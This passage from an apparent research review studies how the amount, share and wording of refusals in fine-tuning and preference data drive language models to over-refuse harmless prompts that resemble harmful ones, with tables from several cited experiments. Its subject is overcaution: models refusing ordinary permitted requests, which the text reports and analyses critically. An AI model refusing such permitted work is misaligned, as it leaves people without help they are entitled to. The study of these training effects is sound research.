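Suppose a dataset has 90 harmful prompts on which a refusal is preferred to an answer and 10 lookalikes on which an answer is preferred to a refusal. No two labels contradict each other, since every prompt is different. But a model that cannot distinguish the two groups is in effect trained on one kind of prompt, on which refusal is preferred 90% of the time. Adding more lookalikes lowers that share. The table again uses $\beta=0.1$ and a starting refusal rate of 10%.

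| Lookalikes in the data | Share of pairs won by refusal | Odds multiplied by | Refusal rate on both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 3.5 billion | over 99.99% |
| 40 | 69% | 3,300 | 99.7% |
| 70 | 56% | 12 | 58% |
| 90 | 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 110 | 45% | 0.13 | 1.5% |

The first 30 extra lookalikes have almost no effect, but the next 50 bring the model from near-uniform refusal back to its starting refusal rate. An experimenter who tried only the first two mixes could wrongly conclude that lookalikes do not help. The model also refuses fewer harmful prompts at every step, because its two refusal rates cannot change independently.

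Preference pairs for harmful prompts all favor refusing, and pairs for harmless prompts that resemble them all favor answering. If the model can tell the two groups apart perfectly, it learns to refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones, and the ratio between the groups does not affect the ideal outcome.

Most models are probably somewhere in between. Suppose the model recognises a cue, such as a stated wish to hurt someone, that appears in 80% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the lookalikes. With 90 harmful prompts and 10 lookalikes, refusal is the preferred response in 72 of the 74 pairs with the cue and 18 of the 26 without it, so the model refuses nearly everything. With 90 of each, refusal is preferred in 80% of the pairs with the cue and 20% of those without it, so the model refuses only when the cue is present. Each cell in the next table gives the refusal rate on harmful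 prompts, followed by the rate on lookalikes.

| What the model can distinguish | 90 harmful, 10 lookalikes | 90 harmful, 90 lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 100%, about 100% | 10%, 10% |
| The cue | about 100%, about 100% | 80%, 20% |
| Everything | about 100%, about 0% | about 100%, about 0% |

For the model that recognises the cue, the extra lookalikes remove 80 points of over-refusal at a cost of 20 points on harmful prompts.

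Some evidence suggests that real models have the information they need to tell harmful prompts from lookalikes but do not fully use it. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plots the internal representations of both groups in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The groups were visibly separate around layer 13 of 32 and overlapped more in later layers. The plots show much higher-dimensional data in two dimensions, so they could hide a separation that remains in the later layers.

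### Pairs that compare a refusal with an answer

The examples so far use only pairs in which one response refuses and the other answers. Real datasets contain other pairs too:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Direct signal about refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Answer | Refuse prompts like this more often |
| Answer | Refusal | Refuse prompts like this less often |
| Answer | Another answer | None |
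| Refusal | Another refusal | None |

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. If every pair in a dataset contains either two refusals or two answers, a model can therefore fit the data at any refusal rate.

This is why the overall share of refusals is a poor guide. In the first section's invented dataset of 10,000 pairs, a refusal is the chosen response in 6% of pairs. But only 750 pairs compare a refusal with an answer, and the refusal is chosen in 60% of those. If the model could not tell the prompts in those 750 pairs apart, the ideal outcome would depend on that 60% and would not change if the developer removed the other 9,250 pairs.

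In practice, pairs with no direct signal can still affect refusals. In the first section's example of likelihood displacement, Razin and colleagues trained models mostly on pairs of two refusals, and the models came to refuse less often. Refusals fell similarly when they trained only on the pairs of two refusals or only on the pairs of two non-refusals. This is consistent with the classification, because the loss does not determine the refusal rate for these pairs, so the rate depends on side effects of the path that training takes.

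Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in the refusal rate by filtering out pairs with similar responses, but only when they discarded at least 85% of the data. In the original data, each model had generated both responses in a pair itself, which probably made them unusually alike. When the researchers instead used responses from a varied set of other models, the refusal rate did not fall.

Partial refusals do not fit neatly into the table. A cautious answer that beats a refusal on one prompt and loses to a full answer on another can indirectly link refusals to full answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* identifies such connections between compared responses and the strength of annotators' preferences as the two factors that determine how efficiently the model learns.

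### Predictions for experiments

Several predictions follow for experiments that change the data and measure refusals on both harmful and harmless prompts:

- If refusals beat answers in a larger share of pairs on similar prompts, the model will refuse both harmful prompts and lookalikes more often. The change will be steepest where the pairs are close to evenly split.
- Adding lookalikes on which an answer beats a refusal will reduce over-refusal. It will cost fewer refusals of harmful prompts in models that are better at telling the two apart.
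- Adding the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, or of pairs with two answers, will do much less.
- Conflicting labels on the same prompts will shrink the score gap. An even split will leave the model refusing about as often as it did before, which may be far from half the time.
- Adding more pairs without changing $q$ will bring the model closer to the ideal outcome, but will not change that outcome unless the model has to compromise between prompts.

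Tanwar and Atanasova provide a loose test of the shrinking gap. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, or both. Even when a model trained on both made the right choice, its scores were closer to zero than those of the specialised models. Conflicting labels would produce this pattern. But the two parts of HH-RLHF come from different conversations, so the weaker scores might instead come from the difficulty of fitting two kinds of judgement in one model.

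### Refusal margins

Because the derivation is about log-odds, testing it properly requires measuring probabilities as well as counting refusals. Chen and colleagues did this for lookalikes, using the refusal margin

$$m(x)=\log p(R\mid x)-\log p(A\mid x)$$

where $R$ is a particular refusal and $A$ a particular helpful answer. Ideal DPO training would change this margin by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Chen and colleagues used SFT, however, which has no such amplification. If 70% of the examples that a model cannot tell apart contain refusals, ideal SFT gives a 70% refusal rate. Their results therefore test whether refusals spread from harmful prompts to lookalikes, and leave the exponent $1/\beta$ untested.

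To measure this spread, they calculated what a single training step on harmful prompts paired with refusals would do to the margin on a lookalike. For a small learning rate $\eta$,

$$\text{change in } m \approx \eta\,\langle g_R-g_A,\ \bar g\rangle$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the loss on the harmful prompts, which determines the direction of the training step. $g_R$ and $g_A$ are the gradients for training the model to refuse the lookalike and to answer it. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is larger when two gradients point the same way. The margin rises if $\bar g$ has a larger inner product with $g_R$ than with $g_A$, so that learning to refuse harmful prompts favors refusing the lookalike over answering it.

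Chen and colleagues tested a stricter condition that guarantees such a rise for small enough steps. It held for 70–84% of 200 lookalikes across three models and five points in training. The predicted changes correlated only weakly with the changes observed after a real step (0.24 to 0.37, depending on the model). The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect on most lookalikes but is little help in estimating its size on any one of them.

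Their measurements also suggest that, unlike in the idealised derivation, a refusal example and an answer example do not simply cancel out. Ten directions accounted for 78% of the gradients' total squared size when harmful prompts were paired with refusals, 57% when harmless prompts were paired with the same refusals, and 29% when harmless prompts were paired with helpful answers. Updates from refusals are more alike than updates from varied answers, so they may build up faster.

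But training on correct answers to lookalikes can outweigh this build-up. Chen and colleagues trained each model on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with answers and 100 lookalikes with answers. The average margin on held-out lookalikes fell from positive to negative in all three models. The last two columns show the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that each model answered.

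| Model | Margin before | Margin after | Answered before | Answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 0.187 | −0.086 | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.215 | −0.093 | 26.5% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.159 | −0.081 | 20.0% | 59.0% |

The margin fell by a similar amount in every model, but the share of prompts answered rose by about 40 percentage points in the two Llama models and fell slightly in Gemma. One reason may be that the margin compares two fixed texts, and a model can favour the wording of the helpful text more without becoming more likely to answer in its own words. The margins also appear to be averages per token (a word or part of a word), since whole responses would normally differ by far more than 0.2. They therefore cannot be converted into odds of refusing.

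Chen and colleagues also varied the weight of the harmful examples in training, which is close to changing their share of the data. Halving this weight for Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered from 66.0% to 68.6%, but lowered the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, from 96% to 86%. The derivation predicts this trade-off when a model cannot fully separate the two groups.

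They then kept the harmful examples at full weight and removed the part of each lookalike's update that lay along the main refusal directions. The model answered 72.0% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, and 95% of its JailbreakBench responses were safe. Reducing over-refusal therefore need not reduce safety as much as reweighting the data did, at least in this model.

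## Experiments that vary the amount, share and wording of refusals

Several groups have trained the same starting models on datasets that differ in the number or wording of their refusals. Most of these experiments use SFT.

### Adding safety examples to general data

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, ran an early experiment whose data and method several later studies reuse. They took 20,000 general instructions with answers from Alpaca, a public dataset, and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples, which made up between 0.5% and 9.1% of the total. The safety prompts came from hostile questions that paid workers had used to provoke an Anthropic model. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote safe responses, most of them refusals. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixes and got similar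 results with all three.

Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions in a manual check. Harmfulness, as scored by a separate model, began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and Bianchi and colleagues judged 500 to 1,000 enough for a substantial reduction. Over-refusal also increased as safety examples were added. With 2,000 of them, LLaMA 7B was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, taken from an early version of XSTest. With only 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, but the rate is still far too high to be due to chance.

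Adding safety examples hardly changed scores on general benchmarks. LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on open-ended instructions rose from 30.2% to 33.0%, a difference within the noise. Meta had reported a similar result for Llama 2. A developer who checked only general ability would therefore have missed the over-refusal.

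The number of safety examples and their share of the data rose together, because the number of general examples stayed at 20,000. The experiment therefore can't show whether 2,000 safety examples would have the same effect in a dataset ten times larger. Bianchi and colleagues also suspected that over-refusal arose partly because the safety data had too few prompts like those in XSTest, but they did not test this.

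One experiment varied the form of the prompts. Models trained on questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same questions rewritten as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). An equal mix of the two forms worked about as well as instructions alone. So two datasets with the same number of refusals can give different amounts of protection, depending on whether their prompts resemble those that users will send.

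### Training on refusals alone

The Arabic study by Zbib and colleagues, which covers five models and 130 training runs, includes the extreme case of training only on refusals. They trained each model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, 32 at a time, and tested it at intervals. Each cell below gives the refusal rate on benign prompts, then the rate on harmful prompts.

| Model | Before training | After 160 examples | After 320 | After 640 | After 960 | After 3,200 |
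|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.3%, 86.0% | 30.0%, 92.3% | 99.9%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 99.9%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 29.2%, 74.6% | 46.3%, 87.5% | 96.0%, 99.9% | 96.8%, 100% | 96.8%, 100% | 97.1%, 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.4%, 79.9% | 26.5%, 92.7% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5%, 71.0% | 9.5%, 72.3% | 15.7%, 85.2% | 37.8%, 95.7% | 82.8%, 100% | 93.7%, 100% |
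| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2%, 70.0% | 9.4%, 74.2% | 18.4%, 92.0% | 65.6%, 99.7% | 85.4%, 99.8% | 94.9%, 100% |

Three models refused nearly everything after ten training steps (320 examples), and both Qwen models refused more than 80% of benign prompts by step 30. The previous section's derivation predicts this when no example favours an answer. A model fits such data best by refusing every prompt, and more training brings it closer to doing so.

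Refusals of harmful prompts rose before refusals of harmless ones, so for only a few steps, each Qwen model was much safer but did not yet refuse most harmless prompts.

### Mixing refusals with helpful answers

Zbib and colleagues then mixed the refusals with helpful answers to ordinary prompts, varying the share of refusals from 5% to 30%. The next table compares the smallest and largest shares they tried in each model. For Fanar, the largest was 25%.

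| Model | Before SFT | 5% refusals | 25% or 30% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4%, 86.2% | 17.7%, 92.4% | 28.1%, 94.7% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8%, 74.7% | 8.6%, 79.0% | 14.9%, 88.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6%, 79.6% | 26.1%, 93.5% | 35.9%, 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5%, 71.1% | 22.6%, 92.0% | 35.3%, 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3%, 69.9% | 18.8%, 92.0% | 30.6%, 96.0% |

Every model refused more benign and harmful prompts when trained on the mix with more refusals. In every model except Fanar, raising the share of refusals from 5% to 30% raised the refusal rate by 10 to 13 percentage points on benign prompts but only 2 to 4 points on harmful ones. Most of the gain on harmful prompts had already come from the first 5%. In Fanar, the larger share added about 6 points on benign prompts and 9 on harmful ones, so it might be worth the extra benign refusals there.

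The overall effect of SFT depended on how often the model already refused harmless prompts. Fanar refused 28.8% of them before SFT and only 8.6% after training on the 5% mix, presumably because the other 95% taught it to answer. The Qwen and Llama models, which had refused few harmless prompts, refused more than twice as many after training on the same proportions.

For each model, the researchers considered the runs that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts and picked the one that refused the fewest harmless prompts. The selected runs refused 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of harmless ones. Refusals made up 5% of the training data in the selected runs for four models and 20% for Fanar. Raising the target to 95% increased refusals of harmless prompts by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points in four models, and no Fanar run reached it.

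The selected runs can also be set beside the refusal-only runs at the moment when those had similar harmful-prompt refusal rates.

| Model | Refusals only, stopped early | Selected mix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.4%, 92.0% (step 10) | 18.6%, 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.4%, 90.1% (step 15) | 22.6%, 92.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.5%, 92.7% (step 5) | 22.0%, 92.8% |
| ALLaM-7B | 30.0%, 92.3% (step 5) | 16.5%, 92.3% |
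| Fanar-1-9B | 46.3%, 87.5% (step 5) | 14.0%, 90.0% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, mixing in helpful answers and stopping refusal-only training early gave practically the same result. The helpful answers held the model at an operating point that it would otherwise have passed within a few steps, but did not improve the trade-off between the two refusal rates. The mix was much better than stopping early for ALLaM and Fanar, which refused benign requests most often before training. The comparison is loose, since the refusal-only runs used shorter texts and a different numerical format, but it suggests that ordinary helpful examples help more when a model is already too cautious.

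### Why the sweeps are not ratio curves

Zbib and colleagues warn against reading these results as a curve that gives the refusal rate for any share of refusals in the preference data. They tried six mixes in ALLaM, five in Fanar and only three in each of the other models. They also did not equalise the amount of training or keep the exact number of examples in each mix, so runs with different shares of refusals may also have differed in length.

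The study's own data show that the step at which a developer stops training can matter more than the share of refusals in the mix. With that share fixed at 30%, ALLaM's benign refusal rate was 39.9% at step 50, 25.2% at step 100 and 19.5% at step 200. This 20-point fall is about twice the difference in benign refusal rate between ALLaM's 5% and 30% mixes. Llama's rate rose from 35.1% to 42.4%, then fell to 37.1% by the end of its run.

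Results also varied between runs at the same ratio. The researchers tested files with refusals first, answers first, the two interleaved, or in random order, and found no consistent effect of order. However, the training software reshuffled the examples afterwards. At 20% refusals, ALLaM's benign refusal rate ranged from 12.2% to 25.8% across five runs, including the one from the ratio sweep. This range was wider than the one across the whole sweep from 5% to 30% refusals. Repeating the selected configurations with three random seeds gave standard deviations of at most 0.57 points, so chance does not seem to explain a spread of nearly 14 points. Some unrecorded difference between the runs may be responsible.

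The automatic labels add another error. In a balanced sample that people checked, the judge model's labels gave refusal rates of 16.7% on benign prompts and 82.0% on harmful ones, while the corrected human labels gave 23.3% and 76.7%. The automatic labels therefore make the absolute rates look too favourable, though comparisons between runs are still valid if the judge makes the same errors on every run.

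The study supports the direction of the effect, since in each of the five models, the mix with the most refusals led to more refusals on both sides than the mix with the fewest. But the best share of refusals for one model is weak evidence about the best share for another.

The gains also carried over poorly to other ways of writing Arabic. The harmful training prompts were machine-translated into Modern Standard Arabic. On harmful prompts in Arabizi (Arabic typed in Latin letters), the selected mix raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate only from 30.0% to 43.3%. Llama had the highest rate of any model, 88.6%, but it also refused 57.1% of the harmless Arabizi prompts. Zbib and colleagues consider the translated data a likely explanation but not a proven one, since they did not train on Arabizi. This explanation would fit Bianchi and colleagues' finding that training on refusals of questions protects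 less well against instructions.

### Refusals as rejected responses

In the same study, Zbib and colleagues also ran a rare test on preference pairs. After SFT, they applied DPO with one of the two sets described in the first section. The sets differ in whether the helpful answer to a harmless prompt is preferred to another answer or to a refusal. The table shows the runs in which the file interleaved the two kinds of prompt, so Qwen2.5-7B's last figures differ slightly from those quoted earlier.

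| Model | After SFT | DPO, answer beats answer | DPO, answer beats refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5%, 92.3% | 17.3%, 88.0% | 16.3%, 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6%, 92.8% | 17.8%, 85.7% | 17.9%, 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6%, 92.4% | 14.7%, 90.3% | 13.8%, 89.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0%, 92.8% | 28.3%, 94.5% | 31.3%, 96.2% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 14.0%, 90.0% | 30.1%, 97.2% | Not measured |

From the second column of results to the third, replacing 10,000 rejected answers with 10,000 rejected refusals changed the benign refusal rate by about a point or less in three models and raised it by 3 points in Llama. The replacement added pairs that directly favour answering, so going by their number alone, the rate should have fallen sharply. The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the choice of set.

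A likely reason is that the harmless prompts came from a general preference collection, and a model after SFT probably answers most such prompts already. DPO can then widen the gap by making an unlikely refusal even less likely, without changing anything a user would see. This result is consistent with the previous section's prediction that pairs on ordinary prompts would have much less effect than pairs on lookalikes, although the study has no lookalike set for comparison. For the same reason, a count of rejected refusals is of little use unless one also knows which prompts they belong to.

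There is no good explanation for why DPO made Llama and Fanar more cautious and the Qwen models less cautious. Results also differed greatly between two Llama runs on the same answer-beats-answer pairs. One run ended with Llama refusing 29.5% of benign prompts, while the other, which used a file that listed the harmful prompts first, ended with 74.8%. Each file order was tried only once, and the researchers did not control the order in which training actually used the pairs.

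### When safety data contain harmful answers

The safety examples added in the experiments so far were all meant to show safe responses, but some public safety datasets also contain unsafe ones. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, such as school mathematics and translation, and mixed in one safety example for every 100 task examples. The models had already learned to refuse, and the safety examples were meant to keep the task training from weakening this. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe response), averaged over tasks and three test sets.

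| Added safety data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Random examples from Aegis | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Random examples from BeaverTails | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| DataRx selection from Aegis | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| DataRx selection from BeaverTails | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

About 70 to 100 examples labelled as safety data nearly tripled Llama's attack success rate when they came from BeaverTails. Some responses in the two safety datasets are not refusals. One answers a question about slipping an insect into someone's food by explaining how to get a friend to eat one. SFT on an example like this trains the model to comply. Zbib and colleagues also used BeaverTails, but they put its harmful completions on the rejected side of their preference pairs, which trains the model against producing them.

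DataRx is a method for choosing better examples. It looks for prompts on which the dataset's response is a clearer refusal than the model's own. Zhang and colleagues first average the model's internal representations of 100 refusals and of 100 harmful answers. For any prompt and response, they measure how much closer its representation lies to the refusal average than to the harmful one, and average this over all the model's layers. Calling the result $R$, the score of a candidate example is

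$$\text{score}=R(x,y_{\text{data}})-R(x,y_{\text{model}})$$

where $y_{\text{data}}$ is the response in the dataset and $y_{\text{model}}$ is what the model writes for the same prompt $x$. Asked how to deface Mount Rushmore, for example, a model gave a chatty reply with $R=-0.10$, while the dataset's refusal had $R=0.14$, for a high score of 0.24. Asked how to rob the Louvre, the model already refused, and the score was −0.02. The method keeps the examples with the highest scores.

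DataRx considers only harmful prompts with refusals, whereas the random samples draw on the whole dataset, so part of the improvement comes from this filtering. Two other methods in the comparison also kept only such refusals, then sampled them evenly across types of harm. With BeaverTails, they reduced Llama's attack success rate from 59.2% to 27.9% and 31.1%. Filtering out the non-refusals thus accounts for about two thirds of the total reduction, and DataRx's ranking for the rest. The paper reports DataRx's own rate inconsistently, as 13.7% in one table and 17.2% in another, for what appears to be the same setting.

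In a cleaner comparison, Zhang and colleagues divided harmful prompts from Aegis into those that a model already refused and those that it answered unsafely, and paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the prompts answered unsafely made all three models safer than training on those already refused. A refusal that repeats what a model already does changes it little, so two datasets with equal shares of refusals can improve the same model's safety by quite different amounts.

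Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data during training on mathematics problems, and measured over-refusal on XSTest. Lower attack success generally came with more over-refusal, but a larger share of random BeaverTails examples made the models less safe. With Aegis, a small amount made the models much safer, and adding more sometimes raised the attack success rate again. They suggest that the models overfitted to the few kinds of risk in the sample, but they don't test this.

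### Changing the wording while keeping the prompts

*Refuse without Refusal* separately tests the two parts of a typical refusal, the stock statement and the rationale. It rewrites the responses in 256 of the safety examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* in several ways, then trains base models on each version together with the same 1,024 general examples. Because the prompts stay the same, differences between the trained models must come from the responses. The table shows how often each model answered harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from XSTest and a similar test called OKTest.

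| Model | Statement only | Statement, then rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 52% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 47% | 71% |

Leaving out the stock statement raised the share by 20–25 percentage points compared with the usual format of statement and rationale. The gap was about as large in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Compliance with harmful prompts rose only slightly. On one set of malicious instructions, models trained on rationales alone complied with 3–6%, compared with 0–3% for models trained on both parts. When GPT-5.1 judged the same comparison, both groups complied with 2% or less. On four tests that include disguised harmful requests, the two groups did about equally well.

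These models are not good assistants by current standards. The released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 83% of the lookalikes, more than any of the three Llama versions in the table. The experiment shows the effect of a feature of the data when nothing else corrects for it, and it doesn't measure how often a deployed model would refuse.

Length does not explain the difference between rationales and bare statements. Rationales are about four times as long, so the researchers also trained on only the first sentence of each rationale, which made the two almost equal in length. Llama trained this way answered 69% of lookalikes. The content of the rationale does matter. Llama answered 75% when the rationale named the requested act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") and 63% when it referred only to "this kind of behavior". The other three models showed gaps of 9 to 15 points in the same direction.

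The position of the statement also matters. Llama answered 40% of lookalikes when the statement came first in the training responses, 55% when it came in the middle and 56% when it came last. A language model writes from left to right, so a model that has learned to open with "I'm sorry" commits to refusing before it has written anything about the request. After training on both parts, Llama's first word on harmful prompts was almost fixed, with an entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) of 0.04, compared with 1.11 after training on rationales alone. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the figures were 0.25 and 0.84.

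An opening can make models answer fewer lookalikes even if it doesn't express refusal. In another version, every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!" Llama then answered only 45% of lookalikes, nearly as few as with the apology. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, it thanked the user, warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber. Models apparently learn to associate a fixed phrase in safety examples with the cautious text that follows it. The effect was also large in Mistral, which answered 52% with the phrase and 76% without it, but in Qwen the share fell only from 71% to 65%.

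Varying the wording of refusals helped less reliably. With 15 different refusal statements instead of one standard form, the share of lookalikes answered rose from 40% to 55% in Llama and from 52% to 63% in Mistral, but did not change in Gemma. In Mistral, the varied wording also raised compliance with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 1% to 10%.

The researchers also tried to tie refusals to particular words. They added the statement only to training responses whose prompts contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256, and left the rest as rationales. Llama then answered fewer lookalikes containing that word. The share it answered fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 64% to 52% for "steal". The share for "money" fell from 60% to 42% whichever of the other four words the statements were tied to, and to 36% when they were tied to "money" itself, although the paper reports that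 other words were largely unaffected. Each figure is based on 50 prompts, so the difference between 42% and 36% is only three prompts. The link between the chosen word and refusals looks real for "shoot" and "steal" but uncertain for "money".

Evasive wording can cause other problems. Bianchi and colleagues examined MPT-7b-chat, a model whose training data included HH-RLHF. Rather than refusing harmful requests, it often claimed not to understand the question, a common kind of reply in that dataset. Users can't tell from such a reply what the model will or won't do, and a phrase matcher might count it as either a refusal or compliance.

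### Reasoning before the refusal

In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed a rationale before the refusal statement. They fine-tuned 15 base models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,800 general examples and 200 harmful prompts. In the baseline, the harmful prompts had refusals without a rationale. In the other versions, a standard refusal followed a short reflection on the request, written by either the model itself or GPT-4.

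The reflections reduced over-refusal, and GPT-4's worked better than the models' own. Llama-2-70B answered 64% of XSTest's safe prompts in the baseline and 96% after training on GPT-4's reflections, while complying with only 1% of a set of malicious instructions. Some models were slightly less safe after training on their own reflections. Gemma-2-9B complied with 7% of the malicious instructions in the baseline, 10% after training on its own reflections and 3% after training on GPT-4's.

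Every reflection in the training set ends in a refusal. If the trained models had learned only to copy this pattern, they would reflect on the harmless lookalikes and refuse them. They mostly answered them instead, which suggests that writing out the reason for refusing lets a model detect when that reason does not apply. One weakness is that Si and colleagues identified refusals partly by phrase matching, though they also used human evaluation.

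The result fits *Refuse without Refusal*, where a statement at the end did less damage than one at the start. But the size of the benefit differed considerably between the two studies. Moving the statement to the end brought Llama-3.1-8B only to 56%. The studies used different models, rationales and ways of counting partial refusals, any of which could explain the difference.

Studies disagree on whether prompting a model to reason before it answers is enough to reduce refusals. Si and colleagues tried this with released chat models, and the share of XSTest prompts that Gemma-7B answered rose from 52% to 68%. *Refuse without Refusal* added "Let's think step by step." to the prompt and found that it hardly helped models that had learned to open with a refusal statement, with Llama rising only from 40% to 43%. A short cue may not be enough to change an opening that training has made almost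 certain.

### More examples of the same kind

*Refuse without Refusal* also varies the number of safety examples while keeping the number of general examples at 1,024. This shows whether the effect of adding safety examples depends on how the refusals are worded. The figures are the shares of lookalikes that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

| Safety examples | Share of training data | Statement only | Statement, then rationale | Rationale only |
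|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| 512 | 33% | 32% | 37% | 71% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 25% | 36% | 67% |
| 2,048 | 67% | 18% | 34% | 66% |

When the refusals were bare statements, each doubling of their number made the model more cautious, until it answered fewer than one in five lookalikes. The extra refusals barely improved safety, reducing compliance with AdvBench prompts from 3% to 1%. When the examples contained only rationales, increasing their number eightfold did not change the share of lookalikes the model answered.

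Mistral showed a milder version of this. Between the smallest and largest sets, the share of lookalikes it answered fell from 55% to 43% with bare statements and from 76% to 66% with rationales alone. Rationales therefore do not fully prevent the effect of larger sets, though Mistral still answered more lookalikes with the largest set of rationales than with the smallest set of bare statements.

The previous section's distinction between the overall share of refusals and their share on similar prompts helps explain the numbers. Harmful prompts made up between 20% and 67% of the data, but the general examples were ordinary requests, and the researchers had removed prompts unrelated to safety from the rest. At every proportion, therefore, almost all the examples with dangerous-looking prompts were refusals. Adding more examples gave the model more training in refusing such prompts but did not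 change which response the data favoured.

This may also be why the amounts of refusal data in different studies are hard to compare. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* and *Refuse without Refusal* draw on the same pool of safety examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, it took 2,000 of them, 9% of the data, to make LLaMA 7B overcautious on more than half of the XSTest prompts used. In *Refuse without Refusal*, 256 examples were enough for Llama-3.1-8B to leave 61% of XSTest's safe prompts unanswered when the statement came first. Over-refusal does not begin at any single number of refusals. The larger share (20%) is one possible reason for the difference between these results, but the later study also trained for ten passes over the data instead of four, used a newer model and counted half-hearted answers as refusals.

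All the evidence on wording in these experiments comes from SFT. It is less clear whether a stock opening does as much harm in the chosen response of a preference pair. The Index team observed that human-written refusals led to more refusals in DPO, which suggests that wording matters there too, but they gave no figures.

### Over-refusal without refusal examples

One paper appears to contradict all this. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, conclude that safe responses to toxic instructions are not the reason for over-refusal.

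Their method trains a model for safety without showing it a single refusal. They first fine-tuned a base model on general instructions, let it answer toxic prompts, and kept 1,000 responses that a moderation system flagged as harmful. They then trained the base model on general examples in the normal way, while using the harmful responses as examples of what to avoid. The loss is, in simplified form,

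$$L=L_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_t\lVert e_{i,t}-\bar e_{i,t}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the general examples. In the second, $M$ is the number of harmful responses, $e_{i,t}$ is a vector representing the meaning of token $t$ in harmful response $i$, $\bar e_{i,t}$ is the average of such vectors over the tokens to which the model assigns high probability at that point, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Training lowers the loss by increasing the distance between the two vectors, so the model moves towards tokens that differ in meaning from the harmful ones. Lu and colleagues report that harmful data equal to about 0.5% of the general data was enough to make four models safer.

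The training data for these models contained no refusals of toxic prompts, so such examples can't have caused any over-refusal in them. Over-refusal therefore doesn't require refusal examples, though they may still contribute to it when a dataset contains them. *Refuse without Refusal* kept the prompts and changed only the refusals, and over-refusal changed by 20 points or more. Both findings can hold, just as a model can learn to refuse both by imitating refusals and by being penalized for complying.

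One result in *Refuse without Refusal* itself supports Lu and colleagues' position. Models trained on rationales alone, with no stock statement in their safety data, still failed to answer between 24% and 35% of the lookalikes. As with Lu and colleagues' models, all their training on dangerous-looking prompts discouraged answering. Neither dataset deliberately included lookalikes with helpful answers to balance this.

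The result matters for preference data because DPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses. When the rejected response is a harmful answer, this might also make helpful answers to similar-looking harmless prompts less likely, whatever the chosen response says. If so, removing stock refusals from the chosen responses would reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it. To measure how much the chosen and rejected responses each contribute, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one by imitating refusals and the other by penalizing harmful answers, until both refuse harmful prompts at the same rate. They could then compare how many similar-looking harmless prompts each copy refuses.

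## Experiments that add harmless prompts resembling harmful ones

In most of the experiments so far, nearly every training example with a dangerous-looking prompt discouraged the model from answering. Examples that pair harmless but dangerous-looking prompts with helpful answers encourage it to answer. In theory, adding them should weaken protection less in models that are better at telling these prompts from harmful ones.

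### The same harmful prompts with and without lookalikes

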